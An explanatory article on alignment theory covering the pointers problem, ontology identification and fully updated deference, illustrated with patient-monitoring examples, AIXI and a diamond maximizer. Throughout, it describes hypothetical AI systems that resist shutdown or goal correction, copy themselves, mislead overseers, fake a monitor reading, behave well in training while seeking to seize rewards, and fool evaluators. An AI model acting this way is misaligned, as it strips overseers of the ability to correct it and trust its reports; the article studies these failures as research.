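# The pointers problem, ontology identification and fully updated deference in AI alignment

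## Background: goals, world models and correction

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what the people who build and use them intend. The pointers problem, ontology identification and fully updated deference are three open problems in alignment theory. They concern what a goal refers to, how to find that thing in an AI system's model of the world, and whether the system will keep letting people correct it. All three rest on a standard account of agents from decision theory.

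### What the carer wants and what the monitor shows

Suppose a carer watches over a patient overnight from the next room. The carer wants the patient to be well, but can see only a monitor that shows pulse and blood oxygen.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The carer's might assign 100 to a night the patient spends well and 0 to any other night. People choose actions rather than outcomes, and an action can turn out in several ways, so decision theory ranks actions by their expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every outcome *o* it might have, of the utility of *o* multiplied by the probability of *o* given *a*.

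$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The probabilities come from the agent's world model, the internal representation it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. The carer's world model contains a patient, a heart, a sensor clipped to a finger, and the fact that the clip tends to slip when the patient turns over. An observation is what reaches the agent, here the figures on the screen. Whether the patient is well is a latent variable, a quantity in the world model that the agent infers but never observes directly. The ontology of a world model is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The carer's ontology includes fevers and sleep, while a physiologist's model of the same room might include hormone levels and ion channels, and perhaps nothing that matches "well".

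Some made-up numbers show how these parts work together. Before looking at the screen, the carer thinks it 90% likely that the patient is well. The monitor shows a steady trace 95% of the time when the patient is well and 20% of the time when the patient is not, since some kinds of trouble don't affect the pulse. If the carer then sees a steady trace, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises the 90% to about 98%. More steady traces would raise it further, but never to 100%.

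At the start of the night, the carer has two options. Adjusting the drip raises the chance that the patient is well from 90% to 96%. Plugging in a recording makes the monitor show a steady trace whatever happens. The carer's utility function gives 100 points if the patient is well, so the drip scores 96 and the recording 90. If it gave the 100 points for a steady trace instead, the recording would rank higher, scoring 100 to the drip's 92.

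No decent carer would consider the recording, but a machine whose designers could express its goal only in terms of the readings would prefer it. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes a system that learns from examples to recognise a successfully built bridge through its camera, and then has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the lens. The designers can add that trick to the training examples as a failure, but they cannot list every such trick beforehand, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the part that recognises bridges stays fixed.

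### Learning values instead of writing them down

The obvious remedy, writing the goal in terms of the patient's condition, is hard to carry out. *The Value Learning Problem*, a report by Soares, warns that a machine acts as it was programmed to, and that what people formally specify may not match well with what they intend. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an early research group on alignment theory, released the report in January 2015 (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).) Soares opens with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. That instruction omits almost everything else people care about, including what happens to test subjects along the way, and anyone who adds the missing items by hand must still ask what else is missing.

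Greater intelligence does not by itself give an AI the goal its designers meant it to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explained this using Hume's law, the principle that facts about how things are do not settle how they ought to be. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he treats an AI's goal as a further fact about it, beyond an accurate model of reality and excellent planning. A system could fully understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they specified.

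Value learning is the alternative: build an AI that infers what people value from evidence. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on the discussion forum where much of this research appears, credits the suggestion to Daniel Dewey in 2011. The learner considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood. In the notation above, the single utility function gives way to a list of candidates $U_i$, each with a probability that depends on the evidence *E* so far:

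$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid E) \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U_i(o)$$

A new carer is in this position. The patient may mostly want to be free of pain, or may accept some pain to be awake when the family visits, and nobody has written down which. A heavy dose might score 10 on the first candidate goal and 2 on the second, while a light dose scores 4 and 9. If the two goals are equally likely, the light dose has the higher expected score, 6.5 to 6. Then the patient turns down a tablet an hour before visiting time. If the carer takes this as evidence for the second goal and raises its probability to four in five, the expected scores become 8 for the light dose and 3.6 for the heavy one.

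Designers like this approach partly because the instructions may be much shorter. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a rule that arrives at human values after taking in all the available evidence could plausibly be far simpler than a full statement of those values. He adds that, as of 2017, nobody had proposed a formal rule of this sort that withstood initial criticism.

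Evidence also has to single out the right thing. In the Edge piece, Yudkowsky worries about a learner that receives examples of happy, smiling people labelled as high-value events. Those labels fit "people are happy" and "faces are smiling" equally well. The smile plays the same role here as the steady trace on the carer's monitor.

### Why an agent with a fixed goal avoids shutdown

Designers may get the goal wrong, so they will want to be able to fix it afterwards. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) divides the technical side of alignment into two obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective, and designing systems that stay safe when the objective is somewhat wrong. Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its operators correct, modify or shut it down, belongs to the second.

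An agent with a fixed goal lacks this disposition by default, even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose a hospital runs an automated care system whose goal is to keep a patient's pulse between 60 and 80. The nurses see that the patient is spending all day in bed and decide to switch the system off. By its own utility function, the system expects to score 95 if it keeps running and 70 if it stops, because the nurses will then get the patient up and walking, which will raise the pulse above 80 for part of each day. The system will therefore prefer any way of staying on that lowers its score by less than 25 points. Its goal doesn't mention being switched on or off, so this preference comes only from comparing the scores of the two futures. Yudkowsky's Arbital page gives the general condition, which is that an AI will by default try to prevent its shutdown whenever it expects what people do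 afterwards to score lower, on its own utility function, than what it would have done itself. For the same reason, the system has an incentive to stop people from rewriting its goal and to mislead them about what the goal is. A shutdown button that always works would not remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, and if the button were less reliable, the system could also copy itself elsewhere and then let the hardware stop.

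Arbital lists some exceptions. A goal that differs from the designers' intentions only in how it ranks mediocre outcomes may still have the same best outcome, so the system has no reason to resist. The system may expect people to find its plans good enough to leave alone. Or it may lose more by resisting than it would gain by getting its way, as it would here if resisting the nurses took 30 points off its score. Designers don't know how to guarantee any of these conditions, and the last depends on the machine being too weak to resist without a large loss.

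Uncertainty about its goals seems to give a machine a reason to accept correction. A value learner that does not know which utility function is correct can treat someone's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has the wrong one. "The Off-Switch Game" formalizes this idea in a small model where the machine accepts shutdown because it is unsure.

### One system, three problems

Suppose the hospital replaces its crude pulse-keeping system with a value learner. The new system watches the patient, the family and the staff, builds its own world model from the readings and what it sees, and tries to work out what everyone wants for the patient.

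The family most wants the patient to "keep her strength up". They can say when she has more strength and when she has less, and they want her actually to have it, whatever the chart shows. Strength, in their sense, is a latent variable in their world model. The system's model contains muscle mass, appetite, mood, haemoglobin and much else, but it may contain no single quantity that rises and falls with what the family means by strength. People value things as their own minds represent them, and those representations may correspond only roughly to anything outside their minds, or to nothing at all. The pointers problem is to specify what such latent variables correspond to in the world, or in another agent's world model, and to turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI.

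Even if everyone agrees which facts about the patient the goal is about, the engineers must still find where the machine's world model represents them. The model consists of unlabelled numbers that training shaped to predict readings. Suppose the engineers find a number that tracks "infection" and tie the goal to it. Six months later, the system has learned more medicine, and its model has replaced that number with separate quantities for bacterial load, inflammation and immune response. The goal now refers to an entry that no longer exists. An AI's world model may have an ontology that its designers did not choose, and that ontology may change as the AI learns. The ontology identification problem is to locate the object of a goal inside such a model, so that the AI keeps working towards the same external facts.

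In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) defines the problem in nearly the same way, as connecting ontologies to goals so that a change in the ontology does not change the effect of the goals. Pärnpuu then argues that the term covers a wide range of different problems. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Ontology identification problem* partly supports this, since it separates two difficulties, either of which could arise in the hospital example. The engineers may not know what an infection ultimately consists of, or they may know exactly but have no idea how the machine's model encodes it.

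The system has been giving the heavy dose when a nurse reaches for the switch to correct it. Because the system is unsure whether the patient prefers comfort or alertness, it takes the nurse's move as a sign that the heavy dose was wrong, and has good reason to stop. But it could instead keep the nurse from the switch, watch the patient for another week to learn which they prefer, and then dose more precisely than any nurse could. If it expects that plan to go better by its own estimate of what the patient wants, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still unsure. An AI that accepts correction only because it does not know what people want loses its reason to accept it once it expects to find out for itself. Fully updated deference is the problem of keeping such an AI deferential anyway.

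The resistance would do little harm if the week of watching reliably led the system to the right answer, but a flaw in how the system learns from the evidence could leave it confident and mistaken a week later. A machine that has misread "strength" or lost track of "infection" is in that position.

### The names and the literature

Ontology identification is the oldest of the three names. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on Arbital, already refers readers to an article on it. The diamond maximizer is an imagined agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and Yudkowsky uses it to show that the problem arises even for such a simple goal. As of 2017, the page on updated deference described its name for the problem as tentative, and a note traced the observation to work on an earlier proposal for making an AI accept shutdown. Scott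 Alexander brought the argument to a wider readership in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He presents it as MIRI's reply to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, and admits that he struggled for a long time to understand it.

The term "pointers" comes from programming, where a pointer is a value that holds the location of something stored elsewhere. Demski's posts on stable pointers to value used the word for the whole task of robustly pointing an AI at what people want, which he equated with value learning. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, took the name from Demski and narrowed its meaning. Wentworth observes that latent variables feel like real things in the world to the person who has them, rather than parts of a model, and he asks what, if anything, they point to. He thought that he and Demski meant the same problem but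 was not certain. The broader sense is still in use.

Much of this literature consists of forum posts by a small group of researchers who read and answer one another. Yudkowsky wrote the founding pages on two of the three problems, and the early technical reports came from the institute he helped to found. People were still publishing posts that link to Wentworth's in August 2026, but most of the literature has not been peer reviewed, and criticism tends to appear in the comments. Members of the group also make the estimates of how important the problems are. In 2020, Wentworth judged the pointers problem to be the "primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". LessWrong's "open problem" tag is reserved for problems that are relatively crisply stated, unsolved and considered important, and the people who judge their importance are largely the ones who stated them.

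## The pointers problem: valuing things as one's own mind represents them

People forget things, contradict themselves and misjudge what will please them, any of which could make their values hard for a machine to learn. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth excludes these failings by replacing the person with an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The pointers problem still arises, so curing human irrationality would not remove it.

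### An ideal reasoner with latent variables

The reasoner's world model is a causal graph, a network of variables $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ with arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the carer's graph, one arrow runs from "the patient is well" to "the trace on the monitor", and another runs to the trace from "the clip has slipped". The variable $X_a$ stands for the reasoner's own action. The utility function *u* takes the variables as its inputs, and the reasoner picks the action *x* that maximizes

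$$E[\,u(X) \mid do(X_a = x)\,]$$

The *do* indicates that a variable is set rather than observed. A carer who sees a steady trace has evidence that the patient is well, but making the trace steady by plugging in a recording provides no such evidence, because the arrow runs from the patient to the trace.

The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that most of the variables in this graph are latent. The reasoner's eyes detect light and its ears detect vibration, and it has to infer trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about these inferred things as they really are. For example, someone whose friend vanished ten years ago hopes that the friend is living happily, even though they may never find out. This is different from hoping to believe that the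 friend is happy.

The expected value $E[u(X)]$ is therefore only the person's estimate of $u(X)$, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will ever learn the true value. Wentworth came to this idea partly through economics, where contracts cause problems when nobody can tell afterwards what happened. He imagines paying to have his name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer has lost what they paid for and will never know.

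Wentworth uses lazy evaluation, an idea from programming, to explain how a finite mind could have values about a whole world, most of which it will never think about. A short program can define an endless list by giving a rule for producing its entries, and then compute each entry only when it is needed. A world model can likewise be a compact set of rules whose consequences the reasoner works out only where a question requires it.

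The utility function needs no full calculation either, because choosing an action only requires comparing the options. In a comment on a later post by Demski, Wentworth gives the case of a utility function that adds up a separate term for each variable:

$$u(X) = \sum_i f_i(X_i)$$

If a decision affects only $X_3$, the reasoner works out $f_3$ for each option and ignores every other term. Someone choosing between two trains home can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about them, since neither train predictably affects them.

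This is convenient for the reasoner, but it makes them harder to help. An AI meant to raise $u(X)$ has to work with inputs that the person may never have estimated and that may remain uncertain even given all the person's observations. Some of these inputs may not correspond to anything in the AI's own model, or to anything in the world.

### When the estimate improves and the patient does not

An AI that cannot measure $u(X)$ directly might use the person's estimate of it instead, but this can go wrong. In the carer example, which uses made-up numbers, a steady trace raises the carer's estimate of *u* from 90 to 97.7, and an unsteady one lowers it to 36.

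Suppose an AI can either adjust the drip or play the recording before the carer looks at the screen. If it adjusts the drip, the trace will be steady 92% of the time, and the estimate of a carer who doesn't know about the adjustment will average 0.92 × 97.7 + 0.08 × 36, or about 92.8. If the AI plays the recording, the trace will always be steady and the estimate will always be 97.7.

| The AI's action | Average of *u* itself | Carer's average estimate, if not told | Carer's average estimate, if told |
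|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the drip | 96 | 92.8 | 96 |
| Play the recording | 90 | 97.7 | 90 |

An AI that maximizes the uninformed carer's estimate plays the recording, while one that maximizes *u* adjusts the drip. The right-hand column shows why they differ. A carer who knows about the recording ignores the trace and keeps an estimate of 90, while a carer who knows about the drip has an estimate that averages exactly 96. Nobody can fool a perfect Bayesian on average if the Bayesian's model correctly includes what the other party did. The estimate is wrong here because the carer's model doesn't include the recording.

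Wentworth gives an example that involves no trickery. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The AI hasn't yet learned that mass graves matter to people, so it doesn't draw attention to them, and the person usually misses them. Occasionally the person notices a grave, probably in a picture of a news broadcast, and ranks that world low. The AI infers that people dislike worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and then prefers worlds where the killings stay out of the news.

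Demski's follow-up to Wentworth's post, also titled *The Pointers Problem* (2021), treats part of this as a separate difficulty. People can look at only a small part of any possible world, so an AI that searches for options they approve of will tend to find ones with faults in the parts they haven't looked at. Their considered values would take everything into account, but someone has to define "considered". One proposal has AI systems debate before a human judge. Another, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), uses what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown up longer together. Demski asks that any such proposal include both a definition of the improved judgement and a practical way to obtain it.

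The right-hand column of the table suggests a simpler repair, in which the AI describes its possible actions and the person ranks them. In the notation above, the AI would maximize $E[u(X) \mid do(X_{AI} = x)]$, using the person's own model to compute the expectation. Wentworth grants that this might work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model, unlimited computing power and a variable in its model for the AI's action. A real person cannot trace all the consequences of what an advanced AI proposes, and may be wrong even about the ones they can trace. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

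There is no straightforward test of whether the person's model is accurate enough for this purpose. The usual test compares a model's predictions with observations, but here the model has to estimate latent variables well, and some of those may have no true value to compare the estimate with.

### What behaviour leaves open

An AI could skip the questions and infer *u* from what the person does. Even for a perfect reasoner, this cannot work without further assumptions, and the proof is short. Write *o* for what the reasoner observes, *a* for its action and *l* for the latent variables. Then average the utility over everything the reasoner cannot see:

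$$u'(o, a) = \sum_l P(l \mid o, do(a))\; u(o, a, l)$$

An agent with the utility function *u′* cares only about its own observations and actions. But it makes the same choice as the original reasoner in every situation, because the original reasoner was already maximizing this average.

Suppose one carer gives 100 points to the patient being healthy. Another has no interest in the patient, and gives 96 points to adjusting a drip and 90 to plugging in a recording. Both adjust the drip, and nobody could distinguish them using any record of what they do. The difference matters once an AI has a treatment neither carer has heard of. The first would be delighted to learn that the AI had used it, while the second would gain nothing.

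Behaviour is especially uninformative about how much a person values things they cannot affect. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet, but his choices hardly reflect it. Donations and votes give little detail about such concern. If a donor can give one dollar to any of a thousand people, the choice shows which recipient the donor favours, but not how much the donor values a dollar for each of the other 999. A choice among a thousand options carries at most about ten bits of information, far too little to determine a thousand separate values.

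Demski also cites two results. Decision theorists have proved that an agent's choices can determine its utility function uniquely, but the proofs require far more choices than anyone could make. Leonard Savage's version requires the agent's preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including many that make no sense. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that a real person's behaviour fits many combinations of values and irrationality. Favouring simple explanations does not solve this, because a simple explanation can get the values exactly backwards. Armstrong proposes giving the AI some of the assumptions that people use, usually successfully, to interpret one another's behaviour.

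### The dilemma

Even if all this succeeds and the AI has an exact copy of the person's utility function and world model, a variable in that model may have no true value where the model describes the world badly. The table's column for "*u* itself" depends on the assumption that the patient either is or isn't well. Wentworth points out that his account of the hidden killings relies on a similar assumption, because an estimate can be mistaken only if there is a true value to compare it with.

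A physician in the 1600s might want a feverish patient's four humours to be in balance. An AI that plans with the physician's model has a value for every input to *u*, but it also inherits the prediction that bleeding the patient will help, so it will bleed the patient. An AI that plans with modern physiology predicts the fever far better, but it cannot calculate *u* because nothing in its model behaves as black bile was supposed to.

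The second AI's model has its own variables *Y*, and to use *u* it needs a set of functions *g* that turn *Y* into values for the physician's variables. It could then maximize

$$E_{AI}[\,u(g(Y)) \mid do(Y_{AI} = y)\,]$$

Wentworth's pointers problem is to identify those functions, if any exist, and to determine what would make one set of them correct. Jacob Steinhardt had already warned that an AI which infers human values as a latent variable will go wrong if its own model is faulty. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because designers can improve the AI's model but cannot control the person's. Peter de Blanc had proposed a method for the related case of an agent replacing its own ontology, and Vanessa Kosoy later offered a formal model of a learner with latent values.

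Many concepts should translate fairly easily. Wentworth expects even an alien to notice the pattern people call "tree", because it recurs all over the Earth and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. The concept of a perpetual motion machine is harder to translate, because people can describe such a machine but none can exist.

Demski's best-known example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be content merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it seems obvious that an AI should do nothing for this person. Demski agrees that the example looks harmless in this form, so he develops it in stages. He first supposes that almost everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in those terms. This still poses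 no great difficulty if people's beliefs already include how they would live without ghosts, because a good enough AI could infer that too.

In his final version, the believers don't trust their own reaction to the news. They might keep the old rules and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained through ghosts, including truth and family, and keep dancing and physical pleasure. Or they might try to separate what they would have valued anyway from what the belief had distorted. An AI could perhaps predict which they would do, but they would not accept the prediction as a statement of their values. They would want to think it through first, with help.

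One commenter on Demski's post doubts that many minds are built like this, because most of a person's motives, such as the urge to protect their family, don't take ghosts as an input and would stay the same. That seems right for most people and most ghosts. Another commenter notes that the motive for even a small ritual can be unclear, since people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in or because they like the smell, and an AI would have to decide how much each reason counts.

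Demski's example of depression is more persuasive, because people would go on caring about it whatever science discovered. People speak of depression as one hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but Demski reports that many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. If five symptoms tend to occur together, a graph that links every pair needs ten links, while a graph that links each symptom to a latent variable needs five. The simpler graph is easier to use, which may be why minds invent such variables, but using it also commits people to a hidden condition that may not exist. An AI with the detailed graph could understand the symptoms better than any doctor and still have no variable in its model for the depression that people want cured.

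### Translation or trust

Demski describes two ways such an AI could fail. It could adopt the goal of convincing people that depression is over, or it could fall back on their cruder model and treat them badly. Wentworth's approach is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models and have the AI serve the translated values. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and that the person being helped might not ask for the most faithful one.

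Demski prefers to start from that person's own beliefs. He imagines a psychiatrist, trained in research psychology and philosophy, who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they were over their own. An AI could earn trust in the same way. The test would be whether people expect its estimates to track the true value of the variable *as their own model represents it*. Agreement with their estimates would be the wrong test, because an AI could pass it by fooling them.

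Demski concludes from this that an AI should learn people's prior as well as their values. A prior is the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. If an AI is sure that the moon is made of blue cheese and its owner doesn't believe it, the AI may make plans that the owner has good reason to distrust, even if it has a perfect copy of the owner's utility function. If the owner has good grounds for trusting the AI's model, the owner's prior combined with those grounds will also favour the model, so the AI loses nothing by reasoning from the owner's prior.

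When Demski suggested something similar earlier, many readers were appalled, because actual human beliefs are full of errors. He answers that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection. People have had to stop believing in things they cherished before, and they have views about how to do it well. An AI could learn those views and apply them to cases such as ghosts and black bile.

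Wentworth accepts that the best solution needs this kind of reflection, but he disputes the suggestion that no general method of matching concepts exists. He thinks translation is probably solvable as long as the method can report an error when it finds no match, instead of returning a wrong one. For the physician's AI, such a method might return a match for "fever" and an error for "black bile". He is optimistic because he thinks many human concepts follow patterns that any good model would learn, an idea he later developed into the theory of natural latents.

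The two positions are closer than they look. Wentworth's method would need something like Demski's reflection whenever it reported an error, because there is no obviously correct way to proceed. Demski's AI would still need a way to work out that the physician's "fever" and its own account of body temperature concern the same thing. They differ over how often such errors would occur, which is partly an empirical question, and neither offers an estimate.

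Even a correct match would leave an AI with an incentive to change people's values. Demski notes that an AI still uncertain about those values may find it easier to alter them than to satisfy them as they are. One remedy is to have the AI, at each moment, serve the person as they are then, so that it gains nothing by changing them later. Its goal will then shift whenever theirs does. If it instead serves the person as they were when they switched it on, its goal stays fixed, but it may resist if they later want to switch it off.

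Armstrong proposes deleting the routes by which the AI could manipulate people from its model before it plans. Demski finds that this can produce nonsensical plans. Suppose Ben and Sally are equally easy to sway and hear the same remark, but the designers have removed only the AI's influence over Sally from the model. The AI will plan for them to react differently, though they will actually react alike.

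### Does understanding language settle the matter?

The most serious objection to the pointers problem, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo put to Wentworth, is that an advanced AI will understand English very well, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want the words to refer to. Stating a human concept in a sentence would then be enough to find the variables in the AI's model that match it. For example, if a family member tells a language model that the patient should "keep her strength up", it will probably give sensible suggestions without anyone having to work out what "strength" refers to.

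Wentworth replied that an AI can contain the right variable without its designers knowing which one it is or how to build a training signal that refers to it. Suppose they train an AI to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person has in mind, but a design whose side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button will still meet its objective.

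Ngo thought this conflated the problem of finding what a concept corresponds to with the problem of getting an AI to care about it. Ghosts are relevant only to the first. He imagined explaining human happiness to an alien until both sides fully agreed on what it was, then discovering that the alien didn't care. Some aliens might obey any instruction they understood, while others might need a course of rewards, brain surgery or a thousand years of selective breeding. If a pointer has to be enough to produce the desired behaviour, then what counts as a pointer depends on the alien, and the pointers problem begins to look like the whole of alignment.

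Wentworth answered that all the cases share the task of making sure that the phrase, the rewards or the surgery picks out only the intended thing. He sets aside the question of how to make an AI follow a specification once it has one. This usefully narrows his problem, but Ngo's distinction is still needed because language models provide much better evidence about whether an AI can know what a word refers to than about whether its designers have made it pursue that thing.

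Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, adds an intermediate step, an explicit function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. This is more useful than an AI that merely understands human values, because such an AI might keep quiet about them or lie. Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to present constructing such a function as a hard problem in its own right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones in writing almost as reliably as an average person. He expected that designers would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answer as the function. He concludes that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it did, but he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

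Yudkowsky rejects the inference in a comment on Barnett's post. He keeps his older distinction between what an AI knows and what it pursues, and says he never doubted that a superintelligence would be good at prediction. He compares the progress in language models to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well include them if anyone could build it, but they give no reason to expect that anyone can. One of the disputed texts is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a genie gets someone's mother out of a building in a way no child would want. In a note he added later, Yudkowsky explains that the story is about how much information human values contain, and so how much an AI's designers must get it to want, and was never a forecast of what an AI would fail to understand.

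In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a reason to expect the two tasks to differ in difficulty. He said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An error about chemistry leads to failed predictions, and training corrects it, but an AI with the wrong values can predict just as well as one with the right values. Another commenter objected that designers control the training signal and can punish bad conduct as reliably as bad chemistry. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and believes it will get to calculate more of them if it does what its trainers want. It would behave impeccably throughout training, so the designers would have nothing to punish. The example shows that such an AI is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one, which is the main point of disagreement.

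Soares objects instead to Barnett's function itself. In his replies to Barnett, he argues that GPT-4's moral judgements are not in a form that anyone could safely give to a superintelligent optimizer. Barnett asked who could supply a better function if ordinary people can't. Soares thinks sufficiently careful people could, but only indirectly, by describing a process for working out what to want, as CEV does. He also predicted that the multimodal models then on the way, if trained only on material from before 1990, would not come up with an idea of that kind when asked what a superintelligent machine should do.

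The picture-ranking case is a concrete reason to take Soares's complaint seriously. A language model with average human judgement will give a world a low mark if it reads about a genocide there, but a good mark if the description leaves the genocide out, as the person looking at pictures did. A powerful optimizer searching for good marks will find many such descriptions. Barnett's function would avoid this only if its input included everything relevant in the optimizer's world model, in terms the function could judge. Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get an AI to report all of this, and being good at English does not guarantee that it will.

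Language models weaken the case for pessimism in one respect, because they make it harder to believe that an AI's model will contain nothing resembling everyday human concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* goes further, arguing that because today's AIs have to grasp notions like honesty and helpfulness very early, those notions are more likely to shape the AIs' motivations. The essay acknowledges that knowing a concept does not entail being moved by it, but points out that natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare to AI training, could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness.

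An AI that understands honesty will also understand what its trainers are likely to accept as honest. Demski observes that any method that judges an AI only by its outputs has trouble distinguishing a system that has learned the intended concept from one that models the people giving feedback. The two systems give the same answer to most questions. They differ where the trainers have made a mistake, and in those cases the system that models the trainers scores higher.

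## Ontology identification: why even "make diamonds" is hard to specify

Ontology identification would remain a problem even if every word were exact. Vagueness might explain some of the trouble in conveying words such as "happiness" and "depression" to an AI, but a chemist can define the goal of Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer in one sentence. The maximizer also has unlimited computing power, yet in 2015 he still considered writing the program an open problem.

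### What the example leaves out

Yudkowsky measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. The definition on the page originally required bonds to exactly three other carbon atoms, and a reader asked in the comments whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms in graphite bond to three others, so an agent with the original goal would have made graphite instead of diamond.

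A slip like that is easy to correct once someone notices it. With the right number in place, there is little room for argument about what the designers wanted, unlike with "keep her strength up". An agent with unlimited computing power can also work out the consequences of any plan, so a lack of computation can't explain a failure either.

Yudkowsky also describes a simpler, "unreflective" diamond maximizer. It runs on a computer that nothing in the world can damage or alter, never has to reason about itself, and meets no other agents like itself. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), traditional models of rational action all separate the agent from its surroundings in this way, although real agents are part of the world they act on. Soares (2015) gives an example of the problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. An agent can take one prize from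 a box, or crack the box open with a very long calculation and take all ten. But the box contains a thermometer, and it destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. The agent's success therefore depends on how much thinking it does, which a model that puts the agent outside the world cannot represent. The unreflective diamond maximizer doesn't face this problem, and Yudkowsky thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty remaining.

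### How AIXI predicts and plans

The standard model of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. On each turn, AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation, such as a webcam frame, and a reward between 0 and 1.

AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that take a list of actions and output predicted observations and rewards. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. AIXI then discards any program that makes a wrong prediction. If the first four observations are 0, 1, 0, 1, a 10-bit program that alternates between 0 and 1 survives, and so does a 20-bit program that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight. If these were the only survivors, AIXI would assign a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the next observation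 being 0.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions up to some horizon *h*. It scores each sequence by adding up the rewards that the surviving programs *M* predict for it, multiplied by their weights:

$$\text{score}(a_1,\dots,a_h)=\sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)} \sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t(M, a_1,\dots,a_h)$$

It then takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again. This is Soares's simplified version. In the full formula, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out, each later action can depend on what the agent has observed by then.

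*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, so Yudkowsky uses AIXI-tl, a finite variant that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. This still needs far more computing power than any real machine has.

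AIXI is useful here because it predicts so well. Ray Solomonoff, who invented its method of prediction, showed in 1978 that the predictions converge on the true probabilities for any computable source of data. If an agent like this fails to make diamond, the cause must be something other than poor prediction.

### No diamonds in the output

Suppose the designers want AIXI-tl to maximize diamond instead of reward. They need to know, for each surviving program, how much diamond it predicts will exist after each possible action. But each program outputs only predicted observations and rewards. The designers understand those outputs because they match the bits from the webcam. They have no such guide to a program's internal workings. Even if a program contains a simulation of every atom in the room, they don't know what format it uses or where to look for carbon.

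A good predictor may also work in a way that nobody would guess. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates a large universe, finds an advanced civilization that evolved there, and gives it a motive to predict the webcam's next bits. To get an amount of diamond from this program, a rule would have to decode the simulated universe, then the civilization's thoughts, and then find the civilization's closest concept to "diamond". Even then, the rule would help only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there was around AIXI. The designers need one rule for all such programs because they cannot tell beforehand which will predict best.

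Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds avoids this difficulty, because pictures are observations, but it can lead to wireheading. The agent might build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds, without making any diamonds.

Soares considers having people hand out the rewards instead, and penalize the agent whenever they catch it trying to take control of the rewards. He expects this to work only for a while, because an agent that had learned that people control the rewards would keep them happy while it looked for a way to take over permanently. He also cites a real optimizer that found a solution its designers hadn't planned for. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers.

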